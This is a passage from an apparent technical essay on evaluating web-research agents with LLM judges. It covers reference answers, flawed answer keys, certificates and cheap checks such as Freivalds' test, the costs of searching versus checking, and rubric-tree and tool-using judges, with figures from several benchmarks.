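Han and colleagues conclude that reliable grading in such fields needs reference answers computed in advance. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because they never gave the judge access to the database. When they gave it the queries that one of the six systems had run, along with the results, the share of that system's wrong answers that the judge passed fell from 46.6% to 26.0%. With the queries in view, the judge detected when a query calculated a mean where the question asked for a median,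 or when a loose filter mixed two kinds of cell. The reference answer cut the share to 0.8%.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study from the company Hosho, compared the value of facts and model quality more directly. In one test, three judges looked for unsupported claims in text that other models had generated from source documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The best score without the source documents was 0.587, and the worst score with them was 0.775.

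In one example, a system retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that they did not give a cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, and it does look like a sensible refusal to guess. When the same judge also saw the passages, it found a price per square foot in the first one. A judge that knew nothing about building costs could therefore grade this answer correctly by reading the first passage.

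Judges tend to be too generous when they lack the facts. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes that were compared with human labels generally agreed with them. However, Opus 5.5 was not generous overall in the solar-cell study, where the share of right answers it failed was far larger than the share of wrong answers it passed.

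### What a reference answer does

Weak judges can grade well when they have reference answers. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references reached a kappa of 0.63 across all questions, while GPT-4o with its own answers reached 0.52. The small model was bad at solving these questions, but it only had to compare two solutions.

When a judge grades with a key, whoever wrote the key has already solved the question, as GAIA's annotators had. Each question in the business and finance set took about an hour to create, and reviewers verified each answer at least twice. Han and colleagues wrote database queries, which they could do because other people had already collected the records. So the success of a passive judge with a key shows that the solver and the judge can be different, but it does not refute the argument about solving.

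A model can also write the reference solution. Krumdick and colleagues tried references that GPT-4o had written and people had judged correct, and these worked nearly as well as human-written ones. Checking a model's solution instead of writing one can save people much of the effort when the solution is easy to check. But Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge tends to favour its own responses more when it uses its own answers as references.

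A reference answer also settles how to interpret the question. In the solar-cell study, someone has to decide whether cells with several light-absorbing layers, or cells tested under indoor light, count toward the record efficiency. A judge could have every relevant paper and still disagree with the reference answer because it interpreted the question differently. Some of what a reference adds is conventions like these, which a judge can't discover through better research.

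Giving the judge a reference answer works best when a question has one right answer, so it suits short factual answers much better than research reports. News summaries can be good in many different ways, and Kumar and colleagues found that showing the judge a correct reference summary did no better than showing it nothing extra. When the judge also had the original article, adding the reference summary removed 82% of the gain in precision (the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error) that the article had brought.

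### When the key is wrong

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions that Krumdick and colleagues used, and 15 of those answers were wrong or inconsistent. One question was to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 lost a minus sign, got an area of 0 instead of 3, and explained that the three points lie on a line. For years, anyone who ran the benchmark with its standard references was comparing correct answers to this question with a wrong one.

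When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong references, judges marked many more correct answers wrong. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than no reference or one for an unrelated question, presumably because judges rely on a reference that looks relevant.

Reference answers can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that graded 624 answers using only reference answers made five false passes and 66 false fails, most of them because the reference left out an acceptable answer. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. For 26 answers that the original labels had marked wrong but human annotators judged correct, judges with only the references gave average scores between 0.291 and 0.339, while judges with retrieved facts gave average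 scores between 0.645 and 0.780.

Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges overrule a wrong reference answer and grade the response correctly, as a judge that knows the subject might. But most cases in which a judge passed an answer despite a wrong reference were reasoning errors.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied this behaviour in 13 judges by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon, the correct answer to a question about a goalkeeper, with someone unconnected to football. Each judge then graded two answers, one naming Buffon and one naming the replacement. It was supposed to pass only the answer that matched the reference it was given, so a judge that failed everything would score 50%.

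On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the researchers replaced the reference answer with a random one of the same type. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The judges typically erred by failing answers that matched the swapped reference. The drop almost disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with the judge's own mistaken belief, which is good evidence that the judges were grading from memory. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its drop from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points.

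GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points in Lee and colleagues' results, which is evidence against their conclusion that more capable judges have the same problem. On the science questions, the reasoning version of one Qwen model lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. This weakness seems to me mostly gone in newer reasoning models.

Whether that is good news depends on whether the reference answer is correct. If the reference is correct but newer than the judge's training data, a judge that overrules it will fail agents whose answers are up to date. If the reference is wrong, as with the triangle whose area is given as 0, a judge that follows it will fail every agent that calculates the area correctly. The judge can't tell which case it faces without finding out the answer itself, or at least finding some independent evidence about it.

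### When the agent is stronger than the judge

Lin and colleagues tested agents that were generally weaker than their judges, so their results provide little evidence about judges that are weaker than the agent. Krumdick and colleagues expect a judge's verdicts to become less informative as the agent gets stronger relative to the judge, because more of the agent's right answers will be to questions the judge can't answer.

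A judge that grades by comparing answers with its own will fail some correct answers from any agent more accurate than it is. Suppose an agent answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge answers 60. Even if the agent got every question right that the judge did, it also got 30 right that the judge got wrong. The judge fails those 30 because they differ from its own answers, so at least a third of the agent's correct answers are marked wrong, and the agent looks no better than the judge. A lenient judge avoids this by passing nearly everything, but it also passes most of the agent's ten mistakes.

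Developers sometimes try to correct for a judge's errors by collecting human labels for a small sample, measuring how far off the judge's verdicts are, and adjusting its verdicts on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed for an accurate score by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

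A weaker judge can still be useful. Qwen 2.5 7B graded responses from GPT-4o and other models tolerably well once it had the right answers. But the people who need to grade a frontier agent on a new research question may be no more able than the judge to write the answer key. The statistical correction only helps to estimate an average over many answers, so it can't help someone check a single answer, such as the title of the pie-menu author's first paper.

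## Which answers can be checked without finding them again

A judge that can't work out an answer may still be able to confirm one. Suppose someone gives an agent the product of two 1,000-digit primes and asks for the primes. Finding them is practically impossible, but if the agent returned the right pair, anyone could confirm it in a split second by multiplying them. Cook uses this example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* to show how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it.

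A certificate is evidence that lets someone confirm an answer with less work than finding it took. The pair of primes is both the answer and its certificate, but sometimes the solver has to supply something extra. For example, proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but the program that does it can also produce a certificate that another program can check quickly. If answers to research questions came with certificates like these, a judge could grade agents that are much better at research than it is.

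### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication combines two square tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, into a third. With *n* rows and *n* columns, the schoolbook method needs *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries in the product, or *n*³ in all. For *n* = 1,000 that is a billion. A judge that receives a table *C* and the claim that *C* = *AB* could do all of this again and compare. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheaper test:

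1. Choose a random column *r* of *n* numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, and then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two results differ. Otherwise accept it.

A correct *C* always passes. A wrong one passes at most half the time. To see why, let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one entry *d<sub>ij</sub>* that isn't zero. The test misses the error only if every row of *Dr* comes to zero, including row *i*:

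$$d_{ij}\,r_j + \sum_{l \neq j} d_{il}\,r_l = 0$$

Whatever the other entries of *r* are, switching *r<sub>j</sub>* from 0 to 1 changes the left side by *d<sub>ij</sub>*, so the equation can't hold for both values. At least one of these two equally likely values therefore reveals the error. If the only wrong entry in *C* is in its last column, the test detects it exactly when the last entry of *r* is 1.

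If each round uses a fresh random column, a wrong product passes *k* rounds with probability at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. Each round takes about 3*n*² multiplications, or three million for *n* = 1,000. Twenty rounds take 60 million, which is 6% of the number the schoolbook method needs, and leave less than a one-in-a-million chance that a wrong product passes.

Freivalds' test checks a matrix product with less work than computing it, so *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) is wrong to give matrix multiplication as a classic case in which checking takes essentially as much work as computing. The mistake is easy to make because the obvious check is to multiply the matrices again.

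The test never produces the right product, so rejecting *C* shows only that some entry is wrong, not which one or what it should be. The 2<sup>−*k*</sup> bound depends on each round being an independent random choice. Searching the web for the same fact 20 times doesn't give this guarantee, since the search engine may return the same mistaken page every time.

### Why a checker has to be faster than a solver

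Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, treated such tests as a general class, which they called program checkers. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's definition. A checker receives a program *P* that is supposed to solve some problem, one input *I*, and a number *k* that sets how confident it must be. It may also run *P* on other inputs. It has two obligations:

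- If *P* is right on every input, the checker outputs "CORRECT" with probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.
- If *P* is wrong on *I*, the checker outputs "BUGGY" with probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

(If *P* is right on *I* but wrong on some other input, either output is allowed.)

Solving the problem again meets both obligations. Kompella and Adleman note that every problem a computer can solve has a "trivial checker", which runs a correct program and compares the results. To rule this out, they require the checker's own running time, excluding its calls to *P*, the program being checked, to be *o*(*T*), where *T* is the time needed to solve the problem. This means the ratio of the checker's own time to *T* must shrink toward zero as the inputs grow.

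In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) credit the speed requirement to Blum and Kannan and point out that a checker that runs faster than any correct algorithm for the problem must also differ from all of them. This difference is useful because rerunning the same program may catch a passing hardware fault, but a bug will give the same wrong result both times.

Kompella and Adleman's own checker is for computing *a<sup>b</sup>* mod *m* (the remainder when *a<sup>b</sup>* is divided by *m*), the main operation in RSA encryption. It relies on the identity

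$$a^{b} \cdot a^{f} \equiv a^{b+f} \pmod m$$

The checker picks a random *f*, asks the program for *a<sup>f</sup>* and *a<sup>b+f</sup>*, and tests whether the second equals the first times the program's answer for *a<sup>b</sup>*, modulo *m*. If the program is right for most exponents but wrong for *b*, this test usually fails. Most of the procedure establishes that the program is right for most exponents. The fastest method known at the time for computing the power needs multiplications that grow in number with log *b*, while the checker's own multiplications grow with log log *b* and log log *m*. For a 2,048-bit exponent, log *b* is about 2,048 and log log *b* is 11.

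Facts on the web are seldom linked by identities like this, so a judge of web research usually can't test an agent's answers against one another. It has to use the question to check an answer without finding it again.

### Three forms of web question

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls the gap in effort between solving a task and checking the answer "asymmetry of verification". A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some answers take longer to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it's healthy would take years.

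Wei's example from web research is BrowseComp, a benchmark on which he was first author. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how people wrote BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. They started with a known fact as the answer and added conditions until nothing else seemed to fit. They confirmed that a few simple searches didn't reveal the answer, and made the question harder if another person could find it within ten minutes.

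In one BrowseComp question, the agent must find a video game released in 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book and in an Australian photographer's publication, the third inspired a legacy sequel, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. The question has the form "find an *x* that meets these conditions."

$$P_1(x) \wedge P_2(x) \wedge \dots \wedge P_m(x)$$

where each *P* is one of the conditions. The agent may have to consider hundreds of games. The judge has one game and a handful of conditions to look up, and the number of other games in the world makes no difference to it.

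A forward chain is less convenient. It starts from a known *x*, and each hop is a lookup on the result of the one before:

$$y_1 = f_1(x), \quad y_2 = f_2(y_1), \quad \dots, \quad y_m = f_m(y_{m-1})$$

The agent reports only *y<sub>m</sub>*. To check it, the judge needs *y<sub>m−1</sub>*, which the answer doesn't contain, so the judge has to start again from *x*. The shortest chain is a single lookup. Zeng and colleagues give the example of asking how many tokens of context OpenAI's codex-1 agent supported in May 2025. They point out that confirming the answer, 192k, takes nearly as much searching as finding it.

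But their judge had only the question and the answer. If the agent had also supplied a link to OpenAI's documentation, the judge could have opened one page. A link can serve as a certificate for a hop, and a log with a good link for every hop lets the judge follow the chain without repeating the agent's failed searches. The judge still has to read each page and check that it concerns the right person or product.

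Links help much less with questions that ask for the first, the only, the most or how many. "*x* is this author's first paper" means

$$P(x) \wedge \neg\exists y\,\big(P(y) \wedge t(y) < t(x)\big)$$

where *P* means "is a paper by this author" and *t* is the date. The judge can confirm *P*(*x*) by opening the paper. The rest of the formula is about every other paper the author has written, and the agent's answer mentions none of them.

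| What the question asks for | What confirms an answer | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| A thing with certain properties | Evidence for every property | One property that it lacks |
| The end of a chain of lookups | The same result at the end of the chain | A different result at the end of the chain |
| The first or the most | Evidence that it qualifies and that nothing beats it | One earlier or larger case |
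| The only one | Evidence that it qualifies and that nothing else does | A second case |
| How many | Evidence for each case and that there are no more | One case too many, or a counted case that doesn't qualify |

### Proving that nothing is missing

Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, argue that nobody can verify that a list is complete without already having the complete list, and that for many web questions nobody has it. The information is scattered over many sites, and there is no principled point at which to stop searching. They asked which radio show hosted by the virtual singer KAF had the most episodes. One annotator concluded that KAF had never hosted a show. Another found a short series. A more systematic search then found several series with many more episodes. The second annotator's answer would have been wrong even with a working link for every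 episode of the short series.

Cook notes that it's usually harder to show that something doesn't exist than that it does: "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?" Mathematics has ways around this difficulty. Suppose *x* + 2*y* can be at most 4 and 2*x* + *y* at most 5, and we want to make *x* + *y* as large as possible. Someone proposes *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, for a total of 3. Adding the two limits gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 9, so *x* + *y* can't exceed 3, and none of the infinitely many alternatives can be better. Cook says that linear programming, the branch of optimisation that covers such problems, produces certificates of this kind.

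On the web, the nearest equivalent is a source that somebody has already made complete. *CMASS* (2026), a set of tests for search agents, accepts three kinds of proof that a set of answers is complete:

- a document that gives the full list;
- a document that gives its size, so that an auditor who has found that many members can stop;
- a fixed domain, every member of which the auditor has checked.

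The video-game question has a fixed domain. The claim "The fifth was the first with a Chinese dub" depends on only four earlier games, and a judge can look up each of them. When none of these proofs is available, the *CMASS* auditors require a recorded search that finds no further member and leaves no plausible candidate unresolved. The paper states that such a search doesn't prove the set complete.

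A judge needs a complete list to detect missing entries by sampling. Ergün and colleagues describe a quick test of whether a sorting program has lost many of its entries. The test picks a few entries at random from the input and looks each one up in the sorted output. This works because the input is the complete list. If a judge samples from an agent's list of papers instead, it can check whether those papers belong there, but it can't tell whether others are missing.

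Someone can also compile a list of correct answers in advance. Wei calls this front-loading, and his examples include answer keys and a list of famous Dutch footballers for checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player". This is worth doing if a judge will grade thousands of answers to the same question, but for a question that one person asks once, compiling the list may be most of the task.

Wu and colleagues instead designed questions that require an exhaustive search but can be checked in one step. For example, an agent has to find the 2012 Taylor Swift song whose title produces a given MD5 hash. A hash is a scrambled code that a program computes from a text. A search engine can't use it to find the title, so the agent has to collect the titles and try them. With *N* candidates in random order, the agent needs (*N* + 1)/2 attempts on average, while the judge computes one hash. People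 with real questions can't use this check, because they don't know the hash of the answer.

### When a second answer fits the clues

Satisfying every clue doesn't prove that an answer is unique. The reference answer to one BrowseComp question is Rishi Kapoor, but *Bathys* (2026), a paper on a web research system, reports that Matthew Avery Modine also fits the question as written. The paper counts either name as correct.

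There are other such cases. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a method that checks a candidate answer clue by clue. The method helped expose ten faulty items in a sample of 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a related benchmark, and two reviewers confirmed them. In some, the question, answer and evidence were inconsistent, and in others, more than one answer met all the conditions. BrowseComp's question writers could add conditions until they knew of no second answer, but like anyone judging a claim that an answer is the only one, they couldn't search everything.

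Whether checking each clue is enough depends on what the person asking wants. If any game with those properties will do, it is enough, and a judge can pass an answer that differs from the reference. If the person has one particular game in mind, perhaps one they half remember, the question assumes that only one game fits, and checking the clues doesn't prove that.

### The pie-menu question, hop by hop

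The wording of the pie-menu question, as Bhonsle and colleagues quote it, asks for the first paper by "the one that had authored prior papers". A judge could confirm some of its hops much more cheaply than others:

| Hop | Is there a short certificate? |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the 2015 paper | Yes: the library record |
| 2. List its authors | Yes: the same record, because a paper names all its authors |
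| 3. See which author had earlier papers | Partly: one earlier paper shows that an author qualifies, but not that the other author doesn't |
| 4. List that author's papers | Only if a complete list exists |
| 5. Pick the earliest | Yes, given the complete list; otherwise no |

The third hop is easier to check than it looks because the question presupposes that exactly one of the two authors had published before. A judge that accepts this needs to find only one paper from before 2015 by either Murano or Khan, and can ignore the other author.

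The judge can also work backwards from the agent's answer by looking up the title and reading the names on the paper. If neither Murano nor Khan is among them, the judge knows in one step that the answer is wrong. If one of them is, and the paper predates 2015, the judge has also confirmed the third hop, provided that the person listed is not a namesake.

The judge still has to check that the paper is the author's first. A CV listing every publication would settle this, as would an interview in which the author names their first paper. A university profile or a search index might not, since either could leave out early work. So Bhonsle and colleagues' conclusion that a judge must perform the task itself is too strong for most of this question. It's nearly right at the fourth hop, because without an authoritative list the judge has to look for the author's papers just as the agent did. Even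 then, it can't be sure that it has found them all.

### What checking costs in tool calls

Zeng and colleagues measured how much searching it takes to find answers and to check them. They used three open models from 2025, each as both agent and judge. The judge had the same search tools as the agent and a different prompt, which told it not to answer the question itself. It had to extract every condition from the question, search for evidence on each one, and report a confidence score:

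$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{conditions confirmed by search}}{\text{all conditions in the question}}$$

These are the average numbers of tool calls per question, first to find an answer and then to check one. BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp.

| Benchmark | GLM-4.5 | K2 | Qwen3-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 / 18.0 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 32.4 / 11.3 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 48.3 / 9.0 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 |
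| GAIA | 17.4 / 10.6 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 used about four times as many calls to find an answer as to check one. On GAIA, its ratio was 1.6 and K2's was barely above 1. The questions' logical form could explain the difference between the benchmarks, since BrowseComp's questions were built from checkable conditions and GAIA contains chains like the pie-menu question. Zeng and colleagues attribute it to difficulty, with the gap between finding and checking growing as tasks get harder. GAIA's questions are also easier, so these averages can't separate the two explanations.

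The counts measure effort, not success. GLM-4.5 got only 19% to 27% of its BrowseComp answers right in single attempts, depending on how long it had to keep searching, so finding a right answer took far more effort than one average search. Similarly, the judge made 18 calls before it stopped searching, whether or not it reached the correct verdict.

The researchers then tested whether extra calls were more useful for searching or for checking. GLM-4.5 attempted each question eight times, and the most common answer was right on 35.7% of questions. Raising the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 more calls and increased accuracy to 40.8%. Keeping the eight attempts and weighting each answer by the judge's confidence took about 100 more calls and increased accuracy to 45%. K2 improved from around 10% to 15.2% with about 370 more search calls, and to 18% with about 77 checking calls instead.

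In a sample of 100 questions, the lead of 45% over 40.8% is about four questions. The saving in calls is more convincing, but it doesn't depend on the four-to-one ratio, because the agent's searches were much shorter in this experiment. The 560 calls over 24 extra attempts average about 23 per attempt, far below 75.3.

The judge also had an easier job here than one that must pass or fail a single answer. It only had to score right answers higher than wrong ones, which a judge can do even if it scores every answer too high.

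A judge should add little when checking an answer takes as much work as finding it. It did add little on xbench-DeepSearch, the benchmark with the codex-1 question. The most common of GLM-4.5's eight answers was right on 67.6% of questions, and adding the judge raised this to 68.0%.

In the paper's tests, Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for web research, answered 43% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in single attempts. It performed poorly as a judge, so the researchers had GLM-4.5 grade its answers, although GLM-4.5's own accuracy was less than half as high in comparable tests. With 16 attempts per question and votes weighted by GLM-4.5's scores, accuracy rose to 69%. Some of that gain must come from having 16 attempts to choose from, and the paper doesn't report how much. Still, the better solver was the worse judge, as one would expect if checking clues takes different skills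 from finding candidates.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that judges could also check each step during a search. For coding agents, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found this to be poor value. Its baseline agent solved 75.5% of its tasks in an average of 46.4 steps. When the agent proposed five candidates for every step and a judge chose among them, it solved 76.0% in an average of 35.9 steps, but at 2.32 times the total cost. A single check may be cheap, but generating and scoring alternatives at every step cost more than the shorter runs saved.

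### Why refuting an answer can be cheap

To confirm that a game fits ten clues, a judge has to check all ten. To refute it, the judge needs one clue that fails. If a wrong answer fits each clue with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of checks before the judge can stop is

$$\frac{1-p^{10}}{1-p}$$

This is about 2 for *p* = 0.5 and 4.5 for *p* = 0.8. The higher value is probably more realistic, because an agent picks an answer that fits most of the clues it has looked at. A sensible judge would start with the clue that the agent's log covers least.

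The difference is much larger for "first" and "most". A single older paper by the same author refutes the agent's title, while confirming it requires checking that none of the author's other papers is older. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research system of several agents, with judges designed around this difference. Each judge receives one specific claim with its evidence and tries to find a fault in it. The paper argues that this is less open-ended than producing the report, and that a judge of similar ability that solved the whole problem again might only add a second chain of errors.

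A judge can show that a count is too low without doing a complete count. If the agent reports seven cases, the judge only has to find an eighth. Showing that a count is too high requires a complete count, unless the agent has listed its cases, in which case the judge can look for one that doesn't qualify.

Failing to find evidence that an answer fits a clue doesn't refute the answer. In one *FineVerify* case, the right answer was Finland, and one clue was that the country ranked in the OECD's top ten for mammography machines per person in 2023. The judge returned "not found" because the figures appeared only after a user clicked something on the page. *CMASS* has a sound rule that an auditor may exclude a candidate answer only by citing a fact that shows which condition it fails.

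Zeng and colleagues' confidence score does not distinguish between a clue the judge cannot confirm and one it finds to be false. Suppose the judge confirms three of a question's four clues for each of two candidates, then finds nothing on the fourth for one candidate and finds that it is false for the other. Both score 0.75, although the second candidate is certainly wrong and the first may be right. In the pie-menu question, an early but not earliest paper by the right author would also score well despite being wrong, because it meets every condition except "first".

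An answer can still be wrong after a judge has tried and failed to refute it. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) reports that, without its verification module, one judge was right every time it flagged an answer as wrong but missed many wrong answers.

The more often a judge's search would expose a wrong answer, the more a failed search supports the answer. Suppose 60 of 100 answers to "first paper" questions are right, and the judge searches for an older paper in each case. If it would find one for 90% of the wrong answers, 64 answers survive and about 94% of them are right. If it would find one for only 10%, 96 survive and about 63% are right, barely above the original 60%. A few searches might come close to the 90% rate for an author whose early work is all in online indexes, but the 10% rate is more likely for one who began in printed workshop proceedings that nobody has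 scanned.

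## Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge can also split an answer into separate claims and look each one up, without trusting the agent's log or repeating its research. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades web research this way. One of its 130 tasks asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. Nobody can write a single reference answer for this task, because many different shopping lists would be correct and a shop's catalogue keeps changing. But whoever sets the task knows the requirements a correct list must meet, and a judge can check those.

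### A tree of yes-or-no checks

Each task has its own judge, a Python script that organises the checks as a tree. The whole task is at the top. For the furniture task, the budget and the five pieces branch off below it, and a piece such as the wardrobe has yes-or-no checks of its own. The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. The script grades an answer in three stages:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, extracts names, prices and links from the agent's answer. Its instructions are to leave a field empty if the answer doesn't supply it.
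2. The same model decides each yes-or-no check. Some checks need only the answer, such as whether two names match. For others, the model receives the text and a screenshot of the page that the agent cited, and decides whether the page supports the claim. A dead or irrelevant link counts as a no.
3. The script turns these decisions into 1s and 0s and combines them up the tree.

The researchers save a copy of every cited page before grading, so a later price change can't cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

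Because of the rule about links, the judge will fail some true claims. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, often reached the correct page but reported a slightly wrong address. Someone who only wants the fact might accept such an answer, but the judge can't confirm it from the link.

When the script combines the results, it distinguishes critical checks from the rest. If a critical check fails, the node directly above it scores 0. For a node *v* with critical children *K* and non-critical children *N*, the score is

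$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any child in } K \text{ scores below } 1 \\ \text{the mean score of } N & \text{if all of } K \text{ score } 1 \text{ and } N \text{ is not empty} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent's furniture list fits the budget and four of the five pieces meet every condition, but the wardrobe is too wide. The wardrobe's checks are all critical, because a wardrobe that doesn't fit is no use even if the price is right, so it scores 0. The five pieces are non-critical, so the whole answer scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.8. The budget is critical. If the list went over it by a dollar, the answer would score 0 however good the furniture was. (In one task with a budget of $200 to $600, Operator returned a shopping list that came to $1,277.97.)

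Some checks also run only if an earlier one passes. If a task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the script checks the address only if the paper is right. The pie-menu question could work the same way, since there is no point in checking the date of a paper by the wrong author.

Partial credit is useful to developers, but it can make an agent look more reliable than it is. The best agent in the study, OpenAI's Deep Research as of spring 2025, averaged 0.54 but got a perfect score on only 28% of tasks.

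### Seven errors in 720 checks

Gou and colleagues tested the judges on two agents' answers to each of 15 tasks. A person who knew the tasks well but had not worked on the judges made the same 720 yes-or-no decisions as the judges and disagreed with them on 35. One of the judges' developers then reviewed the disagreements with that person, and they traced 27 to human mistakes.

Of the other eight, three were misjudgements by the model. In four, the saved copy of the page had missed a collapsed section containing the relevant text. In the last, the agent had cited two sources that gave different years. The researchers leave that one out and count seven errors, so the judges were right on 99.03% of checks.

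This is a very good result, and people are evidently worse than the judges at reading dozens of pages for small details. It probably overstates the judges' accuracy a little, because nobody re-examined the 685 checks on which the person and the judge agreed, and both could have been wrong on some of them.

The figure is also for single checks, but users care about whole answers. The 720 checks were spread over 30 answers, an average of 24 each, so the seven errors could have affected up to seven of the 30 final scores. One wrong decision on a critical check can turn a perfect score into 0.

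### The work that goes into the tree

Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, drafted each script, and people then revised it in two rounds. In the second round, they ran it on real answers from six agents and fixed the problems they found. At least two people completed each task in full before it entered the benchmark. The benchmark took at least 1,000 hours of human work, or nearly eight hours per task.

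So the judge never has to solve the furniture task, but it relies on people who did. The tree they gave it is more flexible than a reference answer, because it can grade shopping lists that none of them saw. For a new question, though, the judge would have to write the tree itself, with nobody to correct it. The Auto-Eval Judge wrote its own checklists, and one mistakenly included a check on whether an AI agent had travelled to a village.

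The researchers also chose tasks that suit the method. They generally avoided words like "cheapest" and "list all" unless the task had a fixed source or a fixed answer, and they left out claims that a judge can confirm only by combining several pages. Under these rules, the benchmark could include the pie-menu question only if somebody had already established which paper was the author's first.

### Whether smaller checks help

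Unlike a passive judge, the *Mind2Web 2* judges divide the answer into small claims and open web pages. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of dividing the work in *Time to REFLECT*. They planted one error in each of a set of research agents' logs and reports, for example by crediting a claim to a source that doesn't support it. Two annotators confirmed that each error was present in the altered version and absent from the original. For each of the 472 resulting pairs, the judge scored both versions and succeeded only if it scored the original higher.

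When judges read the whole log or report, the best of them succeeded on 45.7% of errors in reasoning, 54.5% of errors in tool use and 47.5% of errors in reports. The judges often failed to notice a planted error, or didn't think it worth a lower mark. Equal scores count as a failure, so a judge that gives every report four out of five would score zero, and a rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than a coin toss.

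Scoring one step or passage at a time helped considerably:

| Judge | Reasoning, whole log | Reasoning, step by step | Whole report | Report, passage by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

This is good evidence for checking claims separately, although reading the whole text worked better for some faults, such as a report that drifts from the question. Even when the judges read the text in small pieces, they missed more than 40% of the errors. One likely reason is that they had only the text, and a false citation is hard to tell from a true one without opening the source.

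### The same judge with and without tools

*AJ-Bench*, published in April 2026, isolates the effect of tools on judging. It contains 516 agent runs on 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. With and without tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini judged the runs.

One search task asked for three films that opened in mainland China and the United States on the same day in 2024. The judge checks the agent's answer one film at a time. In the paper's example, it opened three pages the agent had cited for *The Beekeeper*, found a release date of 12 January 2024 for both countries, and passed the item. The judge did not need to search for films itself.

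The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Tools raised F1 by an average of 13.41 points for GPT-5-mini and 12.85 for DeepSeek across the benchmark's seven parts. Multi-hop search, with 52 tasks from *Mind2Web 2*, is the part closest to the pie-menu question. The table adds balanced accuracy, which is calculated from the paper's error rates and gives right and wrong items equal weight. The last row shows a hypothetical judge for comparison.

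| Judge on multi-hop search | F1 | Right items failed | Wrong items passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | 62.91 | 49.3% | 20.6% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, tools | 82.14 | 17.4% | 36.1% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini, no tools | 68.42 | 37.5% | 39.3% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini, tools | 75.69 | 27.6% | 37.0% | 68% |
| Passes everything | about 80 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Six other models without tools, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had F1 scores between 81.1 and 81.8 on these items, almost as high as DeepSeek with tools. This is weak evidence that a strong model has little need for a browser, because a judge that passed every item would score about 80. About 66% of the items are right, so that judge would have a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1. A score of 81 could come from a judge that is right most of the time or from one that passes nearly everything,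 and the paper gives no error rates for these six models that would show which it was.

The same problem affects DeepSeek's 19-point rise. Without tools, it rejected half of the correct items, probably because its instructions were to reject any claim it couldn't verify. With tools, it could verify far more claims and rejected far fewer correct items, but it also accepted more incorrect ones.

Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure here, because a judge can't raise it by passing everything. With tools, it rose by about eight points for DeepSeek and six for GPT-5-mini. Tools therefore helped, but much less than the F1 scores suggest, and both judges still passed more than a third of the wrong items.

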